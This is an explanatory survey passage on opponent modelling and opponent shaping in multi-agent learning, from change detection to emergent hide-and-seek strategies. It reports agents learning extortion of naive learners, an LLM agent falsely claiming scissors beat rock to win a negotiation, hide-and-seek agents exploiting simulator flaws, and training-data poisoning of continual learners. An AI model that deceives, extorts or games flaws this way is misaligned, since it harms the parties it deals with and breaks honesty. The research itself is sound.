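The sum is the average error when the opponent follows the policy. The fraction is the average error when the opponent picks among the $n$ actions at random, which stands in for every other policy. The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how strict the test is. The method keeps $E$ between zero and a threshold. When the assumed policy's error reaches the threshold, the agent adopts the policy with the lowest error and plays the reply it trained against that policy.

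Mridul and colleagues tested the method on a grid where two predators earn 100 points for catching two prey, minus small penalties for delay and collisions. The "opponent" was the agent's partner, which switched between the two prey every 100 steps. The agent averaged 90.0 points per episode. An agent trained with the same algorithm, but without an estimate of its partner's policy, averaged 60.1 and sometimes failed to catch both prey in time. The partner had only two strategies and the agent had a prepared reply to each, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could learn a new reply.

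The running error also cannot detect a change in strategy if the assumed policy is to play all moves equally often. In rock-paper-scissors, every move then produces an error of 2/3, which equals the allowance, so the running error never changes, even if the opponent plays scissors every round. Mridul and colleagues leave detecting such evenly spread policies to future work.

An agent can also look for changes in its own reward, which requires no opponent model. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly this method detects a change and how many false alarms it causes. In their game, one agent sends a message about a goal's colour and the other moves towards the goal. After 20,000 episodes, they changed which landmark earned the reward. They applied the same statistical test, which compares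 recent values with slightly older ones, to three versions of the reward signal. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Signal tested | Delay in episodes | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward per episode | 18,424 (one run; two missed the change) | 0 |
| Smoothed reward | 104 | 298 |
| Variability of the smoothed reward | 251 | 11 |

The delay of 104 episodes is weak evidence that the detector responded to the change. That detector raised 298 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, or about one every 67, so an alarm would probably have followed the change soon anyway. The detector in the last row raised a false alarm only about every 1,900 episodes, so its alarm after 251 was more likely a response to the change. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva changed the task, not another agent's policy, and a monitor that uses only rewards could not distinguish the two.

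### Recognising a known opponent

If the agent has faced the opponent's new strategy before, it can skip most of the learning. In Bayesian policy reuse, the agent stores a reply to each known type of opponent and the return each reply usually gets against each type. After every episode, it compares its actual return with these records, updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule, and picks the reply with the highest expected return.

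For example, suppose an episode lasts 20 rounds and the agent considers two types of opponent, one that favours rock and one that favours scissors. It is 95% sure that it faces the first. Playing paper should earn about 5 points against the first type and lose about 5 against the second, with a standard deviation of 3.7 in both cases. If the agent loses 4 points, that result is about 18 times as likely against the second type as against the first, so the probability of the first type falls from 95% to 51%.

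An agent cannot always tell from its returns which opponent it faces. For example, an agent that plays the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors has an expected return of 0 against every opponent. Mridul and colleagues describe a deep-learning version, deep BPR+, that uses the opponent's observed behaviour as well as returns.

An agent that uses Bayes' rule can be very slow to react if it assumes that the opponent's type never changes. Suppose the agent watches individual moves and considers the same two types. Each rock doubles the odds in favour of the rock type and each scissors halves them. After 100 rounds against the rock type, the odds are about $2^{25}$, or 34 million, to one. When the opponent switches, the agent needs about 96 rounds to stop playing paper, even though it already had a correct description of the new strategy. A simple remedy is to move a little probability back to all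 the types after every round, in case the opponent has just switched.

| How the agent updates | Rounds before it leaves paper | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every round | 50 | 12.5 |
| Counts the last 20 rounds | 7 | 1.8 |
| Fades old rounds by 5% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Bayes' rule, two known types | 96 | 24.0 |
| The same, spreading 1% of probability evenly each round | 13 | 3.3 |

These figures follow the average course of play, and individual games would vary widely around them.

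### When the opponent matches no known type

A library can also mislead the agent. Suppose its list holds only the earlier pair of types, "half rock" and "uniform", again equally likely at the start, and the opponent plays scissors ten times in a row. The probability of "uniform" becomes

$$\frac{(1/3)^{10}}{(1/3)^{10} + (1/4)^{10}} \approx 95\%.$$

This belief is wrong, because the opponent is playing only scissors, and it leads to the worst possible reply. Against a uniform player, every move earns 0 on average, so the remaining 5% on "half rock" breaks the tie and the agent keeps playing paper. It loses every round, and each new scissors makes it more certain that the opponent is "uniform".

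Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, measured how much worse an agent does in Leduc poker and a negotiation game when its library of strategies lacks the opponent's. On their scale, 0 means playing the best response to the true opponent and 1 means doing as badly as an agent that assumes the opponent acts uniformly at random. One of their methods estimates how often the opponent uses each strategy in the library. When the opponent mixed strategies from the library, the method scored below 0.01 in Leduc after 468 hands. Against opponents outside the library, it did no better than assuming uniformly random play, even after 46,800 hands.

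Nguyen and colleagues also built a method that needs no library. It reached 0.058 against the outside opponents in Leduc, but only after 46,800 hands. In live play over 4,680 hands, it averaged 0.49, while the library methods scored between 1.6 and 3.9, so their models were worse than assuming nothing. The test was harsh because the outside opponents had random action probabilities at every decision and probably resembled no sensible player. A competent opponent's new strategy may be closer to something in the library. No opponent in these tests changed its strategy during play.

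To avoid this, the agent needs a way to conclude that none of its types fits. It can calculate how unlikely the data would be if its most probable type were correct. For example, a uniform player would play scissors ten times in ten rounds with probability 1 in 59,049. But an agent that repeats this test after every round has many chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a threshold that limits the overall probability of a false alarm, however many rounds it observes.

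One solution is to add a catch-all type with no fixed policy. Suppose it predicts each move from the opponent's frequencies so far, starting as if it had already seen each move once. It gives ten scissors in a row a probability of 1/66, far higher than either fixed type does. If the agent initially assigns the catch-all a probability of 1%, ten scissors raise that to about 94%, and the agent switches to rock. The agent can also use the catch-all to detect that an opponent isn't uniform. If the opponent is uniform, the chance that the catch-all ever becomes 100 times as likely as the uniform type to have produced the observed moves is at most 1%, however long the game lasts.

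Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same principle to test whether play still fits an equilibrium. They imagine a gambler who bets that some player could have earned more by always taking one particular action. The gambler starts with 1 and after $t$ rounds has

$$M_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} (1 - \lambda X_s),$$

where $X_s$ is the payoff the player received minus the payoff from the alternative action, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. At an equilibrium no such bet makes money on average. The monitor runs one bet for each action of each player, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches the number of bets divided by the acceptable false-alarm rate.

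Rock-paper-scissors has six bets, so a 5% false-alarm rate gives a threshold of 120. If the agent plays all moves equally and the opponent always plays scissors, the bet on "the agent should have played rock" reaches 120 after about 23 rounds with $\lambda = 0.5$. Smaller deviations take much longer to detect. Halving the possible gain roughly quadruples the upper bound that Gauthier and colleagues prove on the average detection time. That bound assumes play was off equilibrium from the start, so it does not directly cover a switch after a long period without deviation. They also extend the test to Markov games, where it checks whether behaviour still fits a stated policy.

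Detecting a change does not identify the opponent's new strategy, so the agent still has to learn a reply to it. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) compares several methods against an opponent that switches to an unknown strategy at episode 200. A method that could only choose from its policy library failed, as did the network of He and colleagues, which has a fixed number of experts. BPR+, a version of Bayesian policy reuse that can add to its library, detected the change quickly and eventually learned the best reply from scratch. Deep BPR+ did best because it started from what it had learned against similar opponents.

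Experimenting to speed up this learning can worsen the agent's performance. When Nguyen and colleagues made their library-free agent choose at random in 10% of its decisions, its average score against the outside opponents in live play worsened from 0.49 to 1.4. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) points out that the opponent may also learn from each experiment.

### Learning in advance how to adapt

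Developers can also prepare an agent for change by training how it learns. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) treats an agent's strategy as a starting policy plus a procedure for updating it. This is because a pretrained policy can fail against unfamiliar opponents, and an agent earns less reward while it learns during play. Meta-learning sets both parts in advance by having the agent practise adapting to many opponents.

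Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, applied this to opponents that improve over time. Let $L_i$ be the agent's loss, or negative reward, against version $i$ of an opponent. From starting parameters $\theta$, the agent plays a few games against that version and takes a step that reduces its loss:

$$\phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta).$$

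Training then adjusts $\theta$ and the step size $\alpha$ to make $L_{i+1}(\phi)$ small. The agent therefore learns to use games against the opponent's current version to prepare for the next one. This works only if the current version's play contains some information about how the opponent will change. The method updates the agent's policy directly and keeps no separate estimate of the opponent.

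In the main experiment, simulated robots wrestled in a ring. Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained the test opponents beforehand and saved a copy at each stage. The agent faced the next copy in each round of the test. It played only three games per round, while the opponents had played 90 training games between copies. In most cases the meta-learning agents raised their win rates within about 100 games, while agents that adapted in other ways often got worse.

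The meta-learning agents' advantage depended on data being scarce. With more than 50 games per round, ordinary continued training became competitive, while the meta-learning agents did about as well as they had with three games. Al-Shedivat and colleagues had limited them to three learning steps from the same starting point, so they could make little use of extra games. The opponents followed a fixed sequence of versions regardless of what the agent did, and they came from the same kind of training as the opponents it had practised on. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about adapting to an entirely different kind of strategy.

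### Adapting from the record of play

A network that takes in the history of play can change its behaviour without changing its parameters. StratFormer (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026), built for Leduc poker, is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. At every decision by either player, it receives the visible cards, the bets, and running totals of how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five kinds of situation. One output predicts the opponent's next action and another chooses the agent's own.

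Caen and colleagues trained their agent in two phases. In the first, the agent played an equilibrium strategy while the network learned to predict opponents. In the second, they trained the agent towards a blend of equilibrium play and the best response to each training opponent, giving the best response more weight against weaker opponents. They tested the result against twelve new opponents, made by shifting the equilibrium strategy towards faults such as calling or raising too much.

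On average, StratFormer won 0.106 big blinds (the unit of betting) more per hand than an equilibrium player did on the same deals. Most of that gain came from one reckless opponent that raised constantly, against which StratFormer won 0.821 more. Its average gain against the other eleven was 0.04. StratFormer won about two thirds of the reckless player's exploitability, the amount a perfect response would have won, and about a tenth of the other opponents' exploitability. Against one opponent that called too often, it did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium player, apparently because it bluffed a player who seldom folds.

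None of these opponents changed strategy during a match, and Caen and colleagues leave that case to future work. The running totals start at the first hand and give older hands full weight, so they would adjust to a switch as slowly as the agent that counts every round. The network also receives recent actions as direct input and might learn to rely on those, but only if its training included opponents that switch.

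Language models can adapt in a similar way by rereading earlier conversations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied repeated negotiations in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*. Just giving a model the history and asking it to improve usually made little difference over 20 negotiations. Their method has the model propose five different strategies at each turn and write a message for each. A second model reads the past negotiations, summarises the opponent's habits and plays the opponent's part. The system simulates the rest of the negotiation for each message and sends the message with the best simulated result.

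The table compares this method with one in which a model evaluates the candidate messages without simulating the opponent's replies. The figures are gains over the same language model with neither method, averaged over ten runs. The paper gives no unit, so the figures are useful mainly for comparison.

| Language model | Buyer, judged | Buyer, simulated | Seller, judged | Seller, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
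| Claude | +0.68 | +3.02 | +2.06 | +2.80 |
| Qwen | +4.06 | +10.04 | +18.10 | +18.54 |
| Llama | −1.82 | +4.80 | +10.64 | +14.74 |

Simulation helped buyers more consistently than sellers. It also depended on having different options to compare. When the model wrote its five messages independently, without first proposing distinct strategies, simulation improved the Qwen buyer's result by only 1.60 and made the Claude and Llama buyers do worse than with no method.

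The opponents in this study kept their own histories and could change from one negotiation to the next, so the study is a better test of adaptation than StratFormer's. But the simulated opponent imitates average past behaviour, so its predictions would reflect a sudden switch only gradually. It is also instructed to assume the best outcome for the agent when unsure. This encourages the agent to try things but makes the predictions most optimistic exactly when the opponent does something new.

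These experiments on adaptation measure reward, regret or prediction accuracy, and they reveal little about safety. Caen and colleagues use the word "safety" to describe StratFormer's small loss, relative to equilibrium play, of 0.05 big blinds per hand against an opponent that plays an equilibrium. But such an opponent does not try to exploit the agent's mistakes, and they report no test against an opponent trained to beat StratFormer. Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect on a group. In a game about exchanging resources, the two agents' combined gains were highest when both used the simulation method.

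### Remembering earlier opponents

An agent that adapts by retraining a network may lose its skill against earlier opponents. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that the same parameters serve every task, so training on a new task moves them away from the values that suited the old one. The loss can be severe after only a little new training. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it can learn both when training alternates between them.

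The obvious way to keep an agent from forgetting how to play earlier opponents is to keep playing them during training. This is a form of replay, and the computation it requires grows with the number of opponents. Other methods penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, or to the network's outputs on old inputs. Van de Ven and colleagues note that reducing forgetting often slows the learning of new material, and that companies often retrain a network from scratch on all their data instead.

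A separate network for each opponent avoids forgetting, but the agent must recognise which opponent it is facing, so this approach has all the difficulties of a library. An agent that adapts from the record of play does not overwrite any parameters, but the record is limited in length, to about 375 hands in StratFormer. StratFormer's running totals go back further, but after an opponent switches strategy, they combine data from the old and new strategies and do not accurately describe either.

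## What happens when the opponent is learning from the agent?

An opponent that learns changes its strategy partly because of what the agent does. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, an agent that correctly estimates that its partner cooperates in nine rounds out of ten will defect, because defecting earns an average of 4.6 points a round and cooperating only 2.7. But a partner that learns from its rewards will find that cooperating now earns it nothing and will start defecting too, which leaves both with 1 point a round. The agent's estimate was accurate at the time, but the agent wrongly treated its partner's policy as something its own play could not affect.

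Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* that a model fitted to past play always lags behind an opponent that is still improving. Updating the model more often shortens the lag but does not remove it, so the agent also needs to predict what the opponent will learn from the agent's next moves. An agent that can predict this can also choose its moves for their effect on the opponent's learning, which researchers call opponent shaping.

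### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first widely used shaping method, known as LOLA. Write $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the parameters of the two policies, and $J_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ and $J_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ for the two expected returns. LOLA assumes that the opponent is a "naive learner", which treats the agent's policy as fixed and takes a small step in whatever direction raises its own return:

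$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} J_2(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. A naive agent would try to raise $J_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA agent tries to raise its return after the opponent has taken that step. For a small step, this is approximately

$$J_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx J_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_2} J_1(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

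The agent now differentiates with respect to its own parameters. The step $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, because the opponent's best direction depends on how the agent plays. This gives the LOLA update, with $\delta$ as the agent's own step size:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta \left( \nabla_{\theta_1} J_1 + \eta \left[ \nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} J_2 \right] \nabla_{\theta_2} J_1 \right).$$

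Without the second term, this is ordinary learning. The matrix in square brackets describes how a change in the agent's policy changes the direction of the opponent's learning, and $\nabla_{\theta_2} J_1$ gives the changes in the opponent that would benefit the agent. Their product moves the agent towards policies that lead the opponent to learn in ways that benefit the agent. The full derivative has a third term, $\eta [\nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} J_1] \nabla_{\theta_2} J_2$, which adjusts the agent to the opponent's predicted step without influencing that step. Foerster and colleagues dropped this term to concentrate on shaping.

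### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In Foerster and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other player gets −3. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

A simplified version shows what the extra term does. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability $p$ after its partner has cooperated and $q$ after its partner has defected, while the partner cooperates with the same probability $y$ in every round. Ignoring the first round and discounting, the agent cooperates in a share $x = py + q(1-y)$ of rounds, and the average payoffs are

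$$J_1 = -2 + 2y - x, \qquad J_2 = -2 + 2x - y.$$

If the agent is naive, its gradient is $-y$ for $p$ and $-(1-y)$ for $q$. Both are negative, so it learns to cooperate less whatever its partner did. The partner's gradient is $2(p-q) - 1$, so it learns to cooperate only if the agent rewards cooperation enough that $p$ exceeds $q$ by more than one half. Two naive learners therefore both end up defecting.

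LOLA's extra term adds $2\eta(2 - p + q)$ to the gradient for $p$ and subtracts the same amount from the gradient for $q$. Suppose all three probabilities start at one half and $\eta = 0.5$. The naive gradients are −0.5 for both $p$ and $q$, while the LOLA gradients are +1.5 for $p$ and −2.5 for $q$. The LOLA agent becomes more willing to cooperate after its partner cooperates and less willing after its partner defects. This moves it towards tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move, and the partner then learns to cooperate.

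The same formula can lead to exploitation. With $\eta = 0.4$, the agent in this simplified game settles at $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0$. This still rewards the partner enough that it cooperates every time, but the agent defects in a quarter of rounds. The agent gets −0.75 a round, better than under mutual cooperation, and the partner gets −1.5, only somewhat better than under mutual defection. Game theorists call this extortion, after a 2012 analysis by William Press and Freeman Dyson.

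In the full experiment, each policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round and pairs of LOLA learners −1.06. When a LOLA learner met a naive one, it got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners, but the LOLA learner gained more. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that assumed its opponent was using LOLA. Against a LOLA learner, this agent got −1.17 and the LOLA learner −1.14, both worse than the −1.04 that two LOLA learners got in the same test. The researchers still expected that other methods could exploit LOLA learners.

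### What LOLA needs to know, and where it fails

To compute the update, a LOLA agent needs its opponent's parameters, rewards and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the parameters from the opponent's recent actions, and so uses an opponent model in the ordinary sense. They ran the test in the Coin Game, where two players collect red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80% of the time, and those that estimated the parameters did so about 60% of the time.

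LOLA is also inconsistent when both sides use it, because each agent assumes that the other is naive. An obvious repair is to assume that the opponent uses LOLA, then that it uses LOLA against a LOLA agent, and so on. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, showed that this sequence may never settle. In one simple game with large learning steps, their measure of inconsistency rose from 128 for LOLA to 131,072 at the sixth level. With steps a tenth as large, it fell from 0.08 to 0.000002. Their own method trains two networks, $f_1$ and $f_2$, to output updates that are correct about each other:

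$$f_1 = \alpha \nabla_{\theta_1} J_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = \alpha \nabla_{\theta_2} J_2(\theta_1 + f_1, \theta_2).$$

This reduced the inconsistency to almost zero at every step size tested in that game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the method reached a nearly optimal total payoff, although it did not find tit-for-tat. The method still requires the opponent's payoffs and parameters.

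LOLA can also push agents away from a stable outcome, one to which ordinary learners would return after a small disturbance. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent updates can have the same problem, although researchers had suspected that inconsistency was the cause. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes the failure to agents acting on the assumption that their opponent will respond. Its remedy keeps the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped. The resulting method blends LOLA with a more cautious one that has strong convergence guarantees, as *LOQA* (2024) explains.

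### Shaping without the opponent's gradients

Model-free shaping avoids these calculations by treating the opponent's whole course of learning as part of the environment. The opponent updates its policy after each episode, while the shaper updates only after many episodes and tries to maximise its total reward over all of them. The shaper can then learn, through ordinary reinforcement learning, that giving up reward in an early episode changes how the opponent plays in later ones. The best-known version, M-FOS, dates from 2022. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the designers of M-FOS were surprised when it rediscovered extortion without an explicit model of the opponent.

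In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to serve as the agent's learning rule. After each 20-round match, the network takes the agent's payoffs and record of play and outputs a change to the probability of each action. It never has access to the opponent's parameters, policy or rewards, though Lee and colleagues used exact values of the game to train it. When the agent played the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, both at first cooperated in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in only 16.4%.

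Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with the agent's policy fixed at its final version from the first match. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on how the agent's policy had changed over time, not on the final policy alone. Two copies of the rule playing each other reached 99.8% mutual cooperation, so testing the rule only against copies of itself would have missed the exploitation.

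Shaping worked less well elsewhere. In Chicken, two players crash and get nothing if neither swerves. M-FOS and a related method had learned to go straight, and agents using the new rule did not swerve either, so the players mostly crashed. In the Coin Game, the new rule was almost identical to ordinary learning. Lee and colleagues suspect that they restricted the form of the rule too much there.

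### Simulating how the opponent will improve

An agent can also use an explicit opponent model to anticipate the opponent's learning. Yu and colleagues' method starts with a basic opponent model, fitted to the opponent's observed moves, and a network that predicts the results of actions in the environment. The agent then simulates play to find the opponent's best replies to the agent's current policy. It trains a copy of the opponent model on those replies to predict how the opponent might play after improving. Repeating the process gives a model of an opponent that has reasoned one level further.

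The agent cannot know which level is right, so it weights the models by Bayes' rule according to how well each predicts the opponent's recent actions. Yu and colleagues report that their agent outperformed earlier methods mainly when facing opponents that were learning or reasoning about it. Looking further ahead improves the simulated replies in principle, but the computation grows exponentially and errors in the simulated environment build up. In games that are neither zero-sum nor fully cooperative, the agent must also see the opponent's rewards while collecting training data.

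*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement. The agent's opponent model predicts how the other player will respond to each action the agent might take. The agent cannot see what the response is worth to the other player, so it swaps the roles and uses its own value estimates instead. It learns a cooperative policy that adds this estimate to its own value and a hostile policy that subtracts it, and switches between them depending on how the other player behaves. Morri and colleagues found that one such agent could get standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The substitution makes sense only if both players have the same actions and similar incentives, and the method so far covers two players.

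### Cooperation through inference during play

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents can learn to cooperate without any special shaping method. They trained networks that take in the whole history of a game, which lets them adapt during play without changing their parameters. Each game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. An agent faced another learning agent in half the games and a simple player with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the other half. The agent had to infer from its opponent's moves which kind it was facing.

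The agents converged to cooperation under two learning algorithms. When Weis and colleagues removed parts of the set-up, agents that trained only against other learning agents ended in mutual defection, and so did agents that received a description of their opponent at the start of each game.

Their explanation is that varied opponents teach an agent to adapt during the game, which makes it exploitable. To test this, they first trained an agent against only the simple players, and it learned to find a good reply to each within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, using the first agent's tendency to adapt to draw it into unequal cooperation. Finally, they had two extortionate agents play and learn against each other. Each pressured the other into cooperating more during the game, and training then reinforced that cooperation.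 An agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to adapt during play, so the opponent has no adaptation to influence.

The study tested each step separately, which makes this account fairly convincing for this game. But under one of the two algorithms, some extortionate pairs later returned to mutual defection. The mechanism also requires both agents to be exploitable and learning. When only one kept learning, as in the frozen-agent test, the result was exploitation. Since the agents had no separate opponent model, the study shows what can happen when agents adapt, rather than how to build better models of opponents.

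### Language models as shapers and as targets

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested model-free shaping with two copies of Gemma 2, a small language model. One copy learned after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, received a running count of past outcomes and learned only after five episodes. The table gives average rewards per round after training.

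| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player that chose heads and tails equally often would lose nothing on average, yet the shaper made its opponent lose almost every round. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting together, but either can settle for a smaller prize alone. Ordinary learners usually settled for the smaller prize, but the shaper got its opponent to hunt with it.

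The same algorithm produced all these results, so whether shaping helps the other learner depends largely on the rewards. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper an extra reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, its opponent earned 2.86 a round instead of 0.10. The opponent used the same learning rule in both cases, and that rule did not protect it. We therefore think shaping can help or harm the other learner, and that cooperation between two shapers is weak evidence of how either would treat a less capable learner.

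Other work tries to train language models that cooperate without being easy to exploit. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy in three social dilemmas. They then used Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that needs no second derivatives. An action's advantage, $A$, is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary training reinforces an action at time $t$ in proportion to the agent's own advantage $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment uses

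$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k^1,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the other player's advantage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. If recent play has gone well for the agent, the sum is positive and training favours actions that help the other player. If it has gone badly, training favours actions that hurt the other player. The result resembles tit-for-tat.

Piche and colleagues tested the trained models in a game where two players exchange messages about how much they value some coins and then divide them. A new agent trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model set to use little reasoning, learned to exploit it. In some games the agent claimed that scissors beat rock, which would have entitled it to more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. A new agent trained the same way against the Advantage Alignment models learned to cooperate instead.

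The method failed in two of eight training runs, which still ended in greedy play, and in all three attempts with a different model family. The trained models exploited partners that always cooperated, earning 44.9 per round while those partners earned 37.1. Training needs access to the other player's advantages, which a real competitor would not provide. The finished models had fixed parameters, so their resistance to exploitation does not show that a model that keeps learning after release would be equally hard to shape.

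### The update rule as a target

An opponent that knows how an agent updates its model can sometimes control exactly what the agent plays. One example is the rock-paper-scissors agent that counts its opponent's moves and plays the best response to the totals, choosing rock when the moves are tied. An opponent that knows this rule can keep the same tally, compute the agent's next move and play whatever beats it.

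| Round | Tally of rock, paper, scissors | Agent plays | Opponent plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | rock | paper |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | scissors | rock |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | paper | scissors |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | rock | paper |

The pattern repeats every three rounds. After 300 rounds the agent has lost 300 points, and its tally shows 100 of each move, which makes the opponent look like an equilibrium player. Keeping a separate tally for each previous move would reveal this cycle, but an opponent that knew about the extra tallies could simulate them too. Any deterministic rule has this weakness, however sophisticated its opponent model.

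Random play limits the damage only in the rounds where the agent uses it. If the agent follows its tally 80% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, the same opponent wins an average of 0.8 points a round. The matching pennies experiment shows that the opponent does not have to know the rule in advance. In that game, Lee and colleagues trained exploiters against their own learning rule. Further training against those exploiters reduced the rule's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144.

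An opponent can also mislead the agent by playing badly until the agent adapts and then switching strategies, as in Li and Huang's poker experiment. Poker researchers call this the "get taught and exploited" problem.

The opponent loses points while teaching the agent, so the simplest version of this strategy can lose more than it gains. In the earlier example, the opponent lost 25 points while the counting agent learned that it favoured rock, then won back only 13 by switching to scissors before the agent changed its play. If the rounds after the switch had been worth ten times as much, the opponent would have won 130 points after losing 25. An agent that learns from many low-stakes encounters and then uses the same model in a high-stakes one is therefore an attractive target.

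Tampering with training data can also do lasting damage. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) studied image classifiers that learned ten classes one after another. They altered the data for one class in six ways and tested three continual-learning methods, for 4,480 runs in all. Giving one class the label of a later class reduced accuracy on the later one by up to 62% on handwritten digits and up to 40% on colour photographs, even though the later class's own training data were clean. Subtle changes to the images of the class being learned brought accuracy on that class close to zero for all three methods. Subtle changes meant to disrupt the next class worked much less consistently and sometimes improved accuracy.

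These experiments involved no games, opponents or opponent models. The attacker could edit training data directly, and in the label experiments it altered every example of a class. An opponent in a game, by contrast, can usually influence the agent's data only through its own moves. The study is evidence that bad data in one round of learning can impair later rounds, but it does not show how easily an opponent could cause such damage through play.

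## Where do new strategies come from, and can training find them first?

If an agent could practise against every strategy it was likely to meet, it would have much less to learn during play. Developers therefore try to generate new strategies in training, before a real opponent finds them. They do this mainly by having learning agents compete with each other. The agents' interaction can produce emergent strategies, which are strategies that nobody designed.

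### Why competition keeps producing new strategies

When one player improves, the others face a different problem and have reason to change their own strategies. If most players of a war game rely on ground troops, aircraft are worth building. Once aircraft are common, players build anti-aircraft guns, and a player who expects the guns can go back to ground troops.

If a game's strategies can be ranked from worst to best, this process can end at the best one. But many games contain cycles, in which strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In these games, which game theorists call non-transitive, players can keep replying to one another forever without becoming any harder to beat.

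Players can cycle through strategies without inventing new ones, as in rock-paper-scissors, which has only three moves. In a richer environment, a player may counter a strategy by using objects or actions that no player had reason to use before.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), in which one to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated playground with random walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders gained a point at each step if all of them were hidden from the seekers and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite reward. The agents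 received no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

The agents learned by self-play, in which an agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. At first the seekers chased the hiders, who ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together into shelters and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to move a ramp up to the shelter and jump in. Within 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the playground and lock them there before building.

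Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, using the ramp to climb onto the box, and riding the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were off the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grip it and carry it along. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

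OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, a shorter account of the project, says that the designers did not know their environment allowed some of these strategies. The agents exploited other flaws besides the one that allowed surfing. Some hiders, for example, left the playground, shielding themselves with boxes. A designer who listed the possible types of seeker by hand would probably have left out the surfer, and an opponent model that had learned that locked ramps keep seekers out would have been wrong. Strategies that depend on a simulator's flaws are also of limited use in preparing for the real world, which will have weaknesses that the simulator lacks.

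The agents' rewards didn't reliably show what they were learning. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to stop the seekers from surfing, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues instead tracked the stages by measuring how far the agents moved objects and how many objects they locked.

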